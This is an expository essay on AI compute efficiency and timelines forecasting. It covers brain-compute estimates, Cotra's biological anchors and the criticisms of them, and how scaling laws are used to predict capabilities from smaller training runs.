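*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. The paper attributes these effects to cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

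Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $100 million can afford it after one year, a start-up with $1 million after three, and a hobbyist with $1,000 after six. By then, the company that spent the first $1 billion can spend the same amount to train a model that would have cost a million times as much with the original methods and hardware, so it will probably have been first to several further capabilities. If savings also grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, its lead is even larger, and the hobbyist has to wait longer than six years.

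The leader's advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute now adds almost nothing, and everyone else has caught up. Driving may be similar. Once a car is far safer than a human driver, most owners will hardly notice further improvement, and small computers will have time to catch up with large ones.

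Pilz and colleagues also expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest investors' models and then spread. This spread is a problem for laws that rely on a fixed amount of compute. They allow for exceptions among specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took.

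### How soon small hardware catches up

A consumer graphics card is the closest comparison for a claim that a car's computer is powerful enough, because both run models that developers trained in a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card costing less than $2,500 with the best models anywhere. The models that fit on the card were about seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve months behind in a public contest where users vote for the better of two answers.

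The longer lag in the contest suggests that developers tune small models for the standard tests. In Epoch AI's data, for example, a Tencent model with about four billion parameters, released in August 2025, scored 61% on a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o had scored 49% in May 2024. But on MMLU-Pro, the small model scored 52% and GPT-4o scored 74%. Someone looking only at the science test would have concluded that four billion parameters were enough to match GPT-4o.

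The same card can also become more useful over time. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a developer said that the RTX 3090 he once used to run Llama 2 now runs a 27-billion-parameter model that is better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. This is one user's judgement, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's measurements. Nvidia introduced the card in 2020, mainly for video games and graphics work, and did not promise buyers this improvement.

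### Results that nobody has reached yet

All these measurements start from a result that somebody has already achieved. Hernandez and Brown began with AlexNet, so they could not count what AlexNet had saved over earlier methods, though they think such savings may often be the largest. They estimate that scaling up an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute. Nobody could have measured that saving before AlphaGo existed.

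The choice of tasks also biases these measurements towards fast progress. Hernandez and Brown studied problems that had attracted a lot of money and on which everyone agreed that progress had been large. Ho and colleagues cite a broader survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found that 30 to 43% had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, but many others had hardly improved at all. Someone who applies a typical rate to an unsolved task therefore assumes that the task will be like those on which progress was large.

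The lowest compute on record for a result is only an upper bound on the minimum needed, in the sense used for sorting and multiplication, and the next method may lower that bound. A record may stand for years because the method is close to the best possible, or because researchers have lost interest in a problem they consider solved.

For Hardware 3, a measured rate would be useful only after Tesla had shown that some network can drive safely without supervision. Tesla has not shown this yet, since FSD v15 still needs an attentive driver. If a network with ten billion parameters, the reported size of v15, eventually succeeds, and the necessary size then halves every 15 months, as the computation per image did after AlexNet, it would take about three years to fall to the 1.9 billion parameters that a Hardware 3 chip could handle at its published bandwidth. With the fault that Musk described,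 the limit is about 0.8 billion parameters, and reaching it would take four and a half years.

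## Estimates from the brain and from evolution

Algorithmic progress can only be measured from a result that some machine has already reached. Estimates for human-level intelligence can start instead from the human brain, which already has it. If a brain does the equivalent of a certain number of operations a second, a computer of that speed might be enough to match it. People have made such estimates since the first electronic computers.

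### From Turing to Kurzweil

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes. Turing thought that computers were already fast enough and that most of the work would be programming. He estimated that about sixty people might finish it in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away.

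Turing's 10⁹ bits are 125 megabytes. Many home computers had that much memory by 2000, but none could play the game at the level he predicted, so he was wrong about the date. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tried the game with modern language models. They told Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, to play an introverted young person, and interrogators took it for the human in 56% of five-minute games, more than the 30% Turing's standard required. At 16 bits per parameter the model takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, so that much storage is enough. Nobody knows whether a program that fits in 10⁹ bits, about 6,500 times less, could do the same.

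In the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". One of the best computers of the time, the IBM 704, performed about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. If one had run continuously since then, it would have done enough arithmetic by now for a language model with ten billion parameters to write two 500-word answers.

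McCarthy kept to this view. In a list of questions and answers about AI that he last revised in 2007, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". The Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976, reached about 160 million operations a second. He claimed only that a suitable program could exist, and the chess experiment with Stockfish supports such a claim for one game. But a Cray-1 could not have trained a modern network. In thirty years it would have performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training GPT-3 took two million times as many.

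Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted when hardware would match the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that this takes 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, says supercomputers reached it in 2008. Cheap hardware also came early. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a $1,500 graphics card from 2020, performs about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations a second. But Moravec had also expected human-level AI by 2010, and it did not exist by then.

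In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2023. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2023 was about 400 times slower than his estimate in ordinary arithmetic, and about 50 times slower in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. His best-known prediction about software, that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, has not been settled. He has a bet on it with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, under rules that set interviews at two hours instead of five minutes.

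### How much the brain computes

Kurzweil got his figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. More recent estimates count the spikes, or electrical pulses, that arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons:

brain FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed such estimates in 2020. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives on average between 0.1 and about 1 spike per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike at a synapse, reproducing them all would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

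The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows which details of a neuron matter. A spike crossing a synapse may amount to one multiplication, or its effect may depend on its exact timing and on what the synapse did in the last few seconds. The branches of a neuron may do calculations of their own. Synapses also change as the brain learns, and a simulation may have to track those changes. Some of this detail is surely irrelevant to thinking, but researchers can't test which parts they can leave out, because they have no working simulation of a brain to remove them from.

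Moravec avoided the question by starting from working software. In 1997 he compared the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with programs for robot vision. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second to do the same job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This method assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per gram as the retina, and that a program from the 1990s was about as efficient as such programs can be.

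The brain uses about 20 watts, so by Landauer's limit it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s was unlikely to be necessary.

By Carlsmith's lowest estimate, one Hardware 3 chip from a 2019 Tesla performs seven times as many operations a second as a human brain. But it could not store nearly as much information as a brain. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each takes one byte to store, the chip would need 25 minutes to read them all once, even at the memory bandwidth Tesla published.

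### Why the brain's speed does not give the cost of training

In 2020 a supercomputer in Japan could perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a human. If the program is a neural network, it must be trained first. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one word or piece of a word. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 900 billion times as much.

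The ratio depends on how much data the network needs to learn from, and brains give conflicting evidence about that. A human learns to read and write in a few years. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in most jobs. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and it isn't obvious whether that evolution should count as part of the training.

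### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, nevertheless tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that developers would have the methods of 2020 and a few years to apply them. She was therefore asking how much compute is enough with known methods, a stricter question than McCarthy's.

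She gave six answers, each tied to a biological quantity, or anchor. Three of them start from the speed of the brain and use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a human does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ if the model resembles the networks of 2020. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8, based on experiments with much smaller networks.

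H is the horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might have to run it for years before anyone could tell whether the model had improved.

One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a human. She assumed three billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model would need about 65 billion examples, and training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In 2020 that would have cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

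For the transformative model, she considered horizons from one second to 32 years and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's compute from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
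| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, typically hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, typically a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low.

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, because networks need more examples than people do and babies are born with useful instincts. She then raised it to 10²⁸ on economic grounds. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft at a professional level, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. If a little more than that were enough for a transformative model, she argued, some rich company would already have built one. This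 argument is reasonable for known methods, but it doesn't carry over to methods that haven't been discovered yet.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that a network could develop from a compact description, as a brain develops from DNA. Cotra doubted this, partly because the mouse genome is about as large as ours. If the idea were right, the model that learns video games would have cost only two or three million dollars, and researchers had tried such things without success.

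### From compute to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon training run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She also expected the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. At these rates, the medium-horizon run would become affordable in about 2044.

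The anchors with higher figures make the overall date later. Cotra's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to Epoch AI's summary, her model put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

In his 2022 essay, Alexander changed the forecast's assumptions. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, removed the long-horizon anchor, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed that prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. The median moved only to about 2065. Some of these changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so they partly cancelled out, and the small shift is weak evidence that the forecast is robust.

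### Evolution as a sufficient budget

The evolution anchor is the strongest attempt to name a budget that must be enough. Evolution produced human intelligence with roughly this much compute, through blind variation and selection, so researchers who can search more cleverly should not need more. Cotra estimated a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods, if developers also had the necessary data and training environments.

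The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that for most of that time the typical animal with neurons was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10²¹ of them are alive at any moment and each performs 10,000 FLOP/s, the total is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

There are good reasons to think people could do better than evolution. AlphaStar's whole training used as much computation as the worms perform in a hundredth of a second, and it learned to do things no worm can. Nothing in nature keeps populations small to save computation, and many animals die from bad luck unrelated to how well their brains work.

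However, nobody could buy this much compute. Running 10⁴¹ FLOP on A100s at top speed would use as much electricity as the world now generates in 1.2 billion years. A proof that this budget is enough would therefore have no practical use until better algorithms or hardware reduced the cost enormously.

The evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP doesn't prove that this much compute is enough, because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that on planets with worms, evolution goes on to produce human-level intelligence only once in a million tries. Anyone who asks about it still lives on a planet where it happened, and sees a history like ours. But a developer who repeated the process once would almost certainly fail. If one run takes C FLOP and succeeds with probability p, the expected compute needed for a success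 is C/p, which here is 10⁴⁷ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

How serious this is depends partly on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers think we should favour theories on which more observers exist. In that case, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and the evolution argument still holds. Others think each of us should reason as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist. On this view, if the universe is large enough to produce some observers even when intelligence rarely evolves, our existence is little evidence of how easily it evolves.

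Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Octopuses and crows learn complicated tasks, although their ancestors separated from ours long ago. We would be here to ask the question even if octopuses weren't clever, so their cleverness is evidence that evolution can reach that level more than once. It doesn't show that evolution could repeat the last step, from clever animals to humans, which we know happened only once.

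Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP includes only the animals' nervous systems, not the bodies and surroundings in which they evolved. Elsewhere in her report, she says she expects an environment to need much less compute than the model in it. That is plausible for a model the size of a human brain. If a virtual world took 10⁸ FLOP per simulated second, it would add almost nothing to the brain's 10¹⁵. The assumption is weakest for nematodes, which dominate her estimate. A nematode's nervous system accounts for only 10⁴ FLOP per second, so the same world would raise the total ten-thousandfold, to 10⁴⁵.

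Cotra gave 10⁴¹ partly as a compromise, since she thought people could improve on evolution but also that she might have left something out. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms and makes an alternative estimate from thermodynamics. Energy gives a rough ceiling on what living things can have computed. Plants and other organisms capture about 10¹⁴ watts from sunlight. If life had used all of that energy since the first neurons to erase bits at Landauer's limit, it would have erased about 10⁵¹ bits. This is ten billion times Cotra's figure, and a simulation could need even more operations, because a computer may need many to imitate one chemical event.

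So the evolution anchor makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that a budget is enough. Even the plausibility assumes that intelligence didn't depend on extreme luck and that an environment needing little compute is good enough.

### What the forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander thought that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics disputed. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and her forecast of their spending was close. But he no longer found her median forecast in the 2050s plausible, and he traced the error largely to one number.

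He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had extended Cotra's approach in 2023 by allowing AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's measurements |
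|---|---|---|
| Gain from algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. Counted from 2020, the slower rate gives a date around 2042 and the faster one around 2032.

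Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She lengthened its halving time from 16 months to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can't work directly on a task that no machine has done. If she had kept 16 months, effective compute would have grown about 4.6-fold a year, and the trillionfold increase would still have taken 18 years.

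Alexander thinks the study misled her because it measured an easy task and algorithms improve faster on hard ones. That explanation is doubtful, because Mertens and colleagues found almost the opposite for language models. The measured threefold gain is also uncertain, for the reasons Ho gives.

The same formula shows why the choice of anchor mattered less than the growth rate. At 10.7-fold growth a year, an anchor that is ten times too low makes the predicted date about one year too early, and one that is a thousand times too low, about three years. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, and growth at that rate would take more than twelve years to cover the gap. Nobody can multiply spending indefinitely, so the later part of that growth would probably take longer.

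With the new figures, Davidson's model puts full automation of the economy in 2030. The faster growth accounts for only part of the change, from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also brought the date forward by replacing the old guess of the compute needed, 10³⁶ FLOP, with one 5,000 times smaller, 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based the new guess on a rough estimate that the AI of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

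### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that opens with Moravec's forecast. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, since we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing the two can't produce knowledge because we don't understand how the brain uses computation or how a future AI will.

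Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He also thought people misread the purpose of her report, and argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, suggested how that might work. If the brain uses the best possible algorithm, we will match it when we have as much compute, and if it uses a worse one, we will match it sooner. But this assumes, as Moravec's forecast for 2010 did, that researchers always find a good algorithm soon after the hardware for it arrives.

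Yudkowsky's other main argument was that human-level AI would come from a new approach that Cotra's model couldn't represent, and probably earlier than she expected. If better algorithms simply halved the compute needed every few years, he wrote, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional Go with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which he considered absurd.

Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, replied that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, after which the gains shrink. In his view, new algorithms extend that range but perform about as well as old ones on a small budget. This fits later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which newer algorithms saved more compute at larger scales. If Xu is right, Yudkowsky is also partly right, because no single halving time describes the progress.

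Alexander finds that no new approach has so far replaced the one Cotra assumed. The largest change came around 2024, when models began using extra inference compute to reason before they answer, but he doesn't count this as the kind of revolution Yudkowsky had in mind. He does credit Yudkowsky with getting the direction right. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first, so the date would be earlier either way.

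Yudkowsky also cited a joke known as Platt's law, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years ahead. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, checked the law against a collection of past predictions and found a median of 25 years ahead, leaving out predicted dates after 2100. The pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds sensible, but it can't show that Cotra did so.

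The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's long report added little to its assumption that the price of compute would keep falling as in Moore's law. Under that assumption, any compute budget eventually becomes affordable, even evolution's. Alexander replied that this is only one of many background assumptions, and that the calculation is still useful once you accept it. But nostalgebraist had also mentioned briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition, which turned out to be the weak point.

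Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also noticed this weakness. Cotra had used wide probability distributions for the anchors but single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Her model's range of dates was therefore too narrow, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

### Why the anchors are still untested

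Alexander suggests that the anchors may have worked too, since their average seems to fit how far AI has come and how far it still has to go. But the measurements he cites test only how quickly effective compute grew, not how much of it is enough for human-level AI.

He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because by early 2026 the best models could do tasks of several hours without having reached human level. Those task lengths come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and measure how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. The argument confuses this measure with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each training example. She explicitly allowed that skills learned from short examples might carry over to long tasks, and a model that can work for a day may have learned mostly by predicting the next word.

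A better test is to see which anchors AI has passed. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest models of 2026 have used the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 50 times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, a tenth of the rate Cotra associated with a transformative model. This counts against the lifetime anchor, although she gave it a long tail of higher values and a model's economic effects may take time to appear. The short-horizon median is 20 times higher than the 2026 estimate, and the medium-horizon median is 60,000 times higher.

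Even the starting point of this comparison is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval implies that six years of algorithmic progress could be equivalent to multiplying compute by as little as 34 or as much as about 22,000. Two people could therefore agree on how much physical compute a model took and still disagree by a factor of 650 about where it stands on Cotra's scale. This problem will remain when someone builds a transformative model. Its training compute will show that one budget was enough with that year's methods, but comparing it with an anchor will still require an estimate of how much compute the model would have needed with 2020 methods.

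## Predicting capability from smaller training runs

A company that is about to spend $100 million on a training run has better evidence than the size of a brain. It can train a series of much smaller models by the same method, measure how their error falls as compute grows, and extend the curve. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

error = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is the training compute. For a language model, the error (or "loss") measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gave the right token a probability p, the error for that token is −ln p, and the law describes the average. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A × C^(−a), is the reducible error. Developers estimate E, A and a from the small runs.

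OpenAI's first scaling law for language models, from 2020, had an exponent a of about 0.05, so ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The error is easy to predict because the curve is so flat. Someone who underestimates the compute by a factor of ten predicts a reducible error only about 12% too high.

The flatness becomes a problem for anyone who wants to know how much compute is enough. If a capability requires the reducible error to fall to R, the compute it takes is

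C = (A / R)^(1/a)

With a = 0.05, the exponent 1/a is 20, so a forecaster who sets R 10% too high will underestimate the compute by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7.

On a steeper curve, a given change in loss corresponds to a smaller change in compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla law has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of text, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. If a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the combined exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154.

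| Mistake in R | Mistake in compute, a = 0.05 | Mistake in compute, a = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 10% | 6.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 20% | 38-fold | 3.3-fold |

### Forecasts that worked

The best-known success comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final error on OpenAI's internal code. The prediction was very accurate, though OpenAI made it shortly after GPT-4's training began and without using any results from that run.

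OpenAI also tried to predict a capability, GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. A model passes a problem if its code works. For models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

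The method needs problems that the small models sometimes solve, because nobody can estimate a trend from scores that are all zero. It therefore can't cover the problems they never solve, which matter most for a claim about a new capability.

Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training records, repeated the experiment in 2026. It trained a series of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest one's error in advance. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the large run of 10²³ FLOP and came within 0.2% of the final error. If the reducible part was a tenth of the total, that is a 2% mistake in the reducible error. Even with a = 0.05, this would change the compute estimate by a factor of only 1.5.

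A developer using a familiar method can estimate quite well how much compute it takes to reach a given error. Nobody can tell from the curve of error against compute how low the error must be for a capability that no model has yet. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) helps a little by reporting that models of different sizes trained on the same mixture of text have similar abilities once they reach the same error. But a lower error does not always bring a better score, and the relation between the two differs greatly between tasks and may change altogether with other training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical error can differ substantially in what they can do.

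### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to be missing from every small model but present in large ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody can predict them just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. If that is right, a developer whose model scores zero on a task can't tell from that score whether the next training run could produce the capability or whether it would take a thousand times more compute.

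Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they found sharp jumps in all-or-nothing measures such as exact answers, while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. For example, if a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all ten tokens of an answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

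Forecasters can therefore follow p while the score is still near zero. Users still see a real jump, because a program with one wrong token in ten usually doesn't run. The choice of measure also doesn't explain every jump, since *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites some that remain under smooth measures.

Even if the probability of the right answer changes smoothly with scale, it may not be enough to predict a score. On a multiple-choice test, a model picks the option it considers most likely, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%, but raises one wrong answer from 25% to 45%, it now gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* studies five model families on twelve tests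 and identifies this dependence on the wrong options as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

### How many tasks are predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed an earlier study that had measured models on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple trend as the error in predicting text fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to forecast.

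The trend for a single task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend, but only because its models were too similar in error to reveal one.

Lourie and colleagues used data from two projects, and they expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties, so the 39% is not the chance that a new task will be predictable. Still, anyone extrapolating on a particular task has to show first that the task is predictable.

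Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. On twelve tests, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in compute, as long as they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed.

If the training text always grows in proportion to the model, the data can't show how much of the improvement came from each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the scaling law's constants poorly determined. The curve may fit the data very well and still predict poorly once a developer changes the ratio of text to model size. Developers often do this because a small model trained on extra text is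 cheaper to run.

The most impressive recent attempt to forecast from models that score near zero is by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave small models help with each problem, for example part of a worked solution, and varied the amount. With enough help, even a weak model solves some problems, so there is a trend to measure. More help turned out to act much like more compute. Above a minimum score, accuracy depended on a single sum:

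β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the amount of help. They estimated the constants from small models with help, then set H to zero to predict a large model without it.

They tested the new method on the Delphi model family with GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9% of them. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth as much, the new method predicted that score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when given models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute. In another family, the ordinary law predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the new method was off by 3 points. Across all families and tests, the median error was 21 points for the ordinary law and 4.3 for the new method.

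The largest Delphi model already existed, so these forecasts, unlike Marin's, were not made in advance. They also depended on repeated runs. With only one training run at most sizes, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The help came from a model that could already do the task. In the Delphi forecast, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters was given the full solution and influenced the small model's choice of each token. Meta had trained that Llama with about seven times as much compute as the model whose score van Adrichem and colleagues were predicting. No such model exists for a capability that no machine has. The simpler kinds of hint need only written solutions, but someone still has to know how to solve the problems.

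Other forecasters predict a model's later scores from the early part of the same training run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the past scores of many models how scores usually change as training continues. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary curve fitting. Such a forecast may help a company decide whether to finish a run, but it comes after the company has bought the computers.

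Researchers can also look for warning signs inside a network, as Marin does with the probabilities behind the answers. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers and watched for a component that keeps track of the previous token. Its appearance almost perfectly predicted the order in which the networks would learn to continue repeated sequences, typically 15% of the training run in advance. But when Howe blocked that ability and gave the networks another use for the component, it still appeared, raising a false alarm in all ten runs. Adding a second condition fixed this. Nobody knows the corresponding components for driving or scientific research.

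### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to infer capability from a model's prediction error without measuring individual tasks. They borrowed Turing's idea that if a judge can't tell a machine's work from an expert's, the machine must be able to do that work. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much training compute would be enough using a scaling law instead of the biological anchors Cotra had used.

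They first treat E as the true unpredictability of human text. The reducible error, D, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. D is also the average evidence per token about whether a human or the model wrote the text, for an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities.

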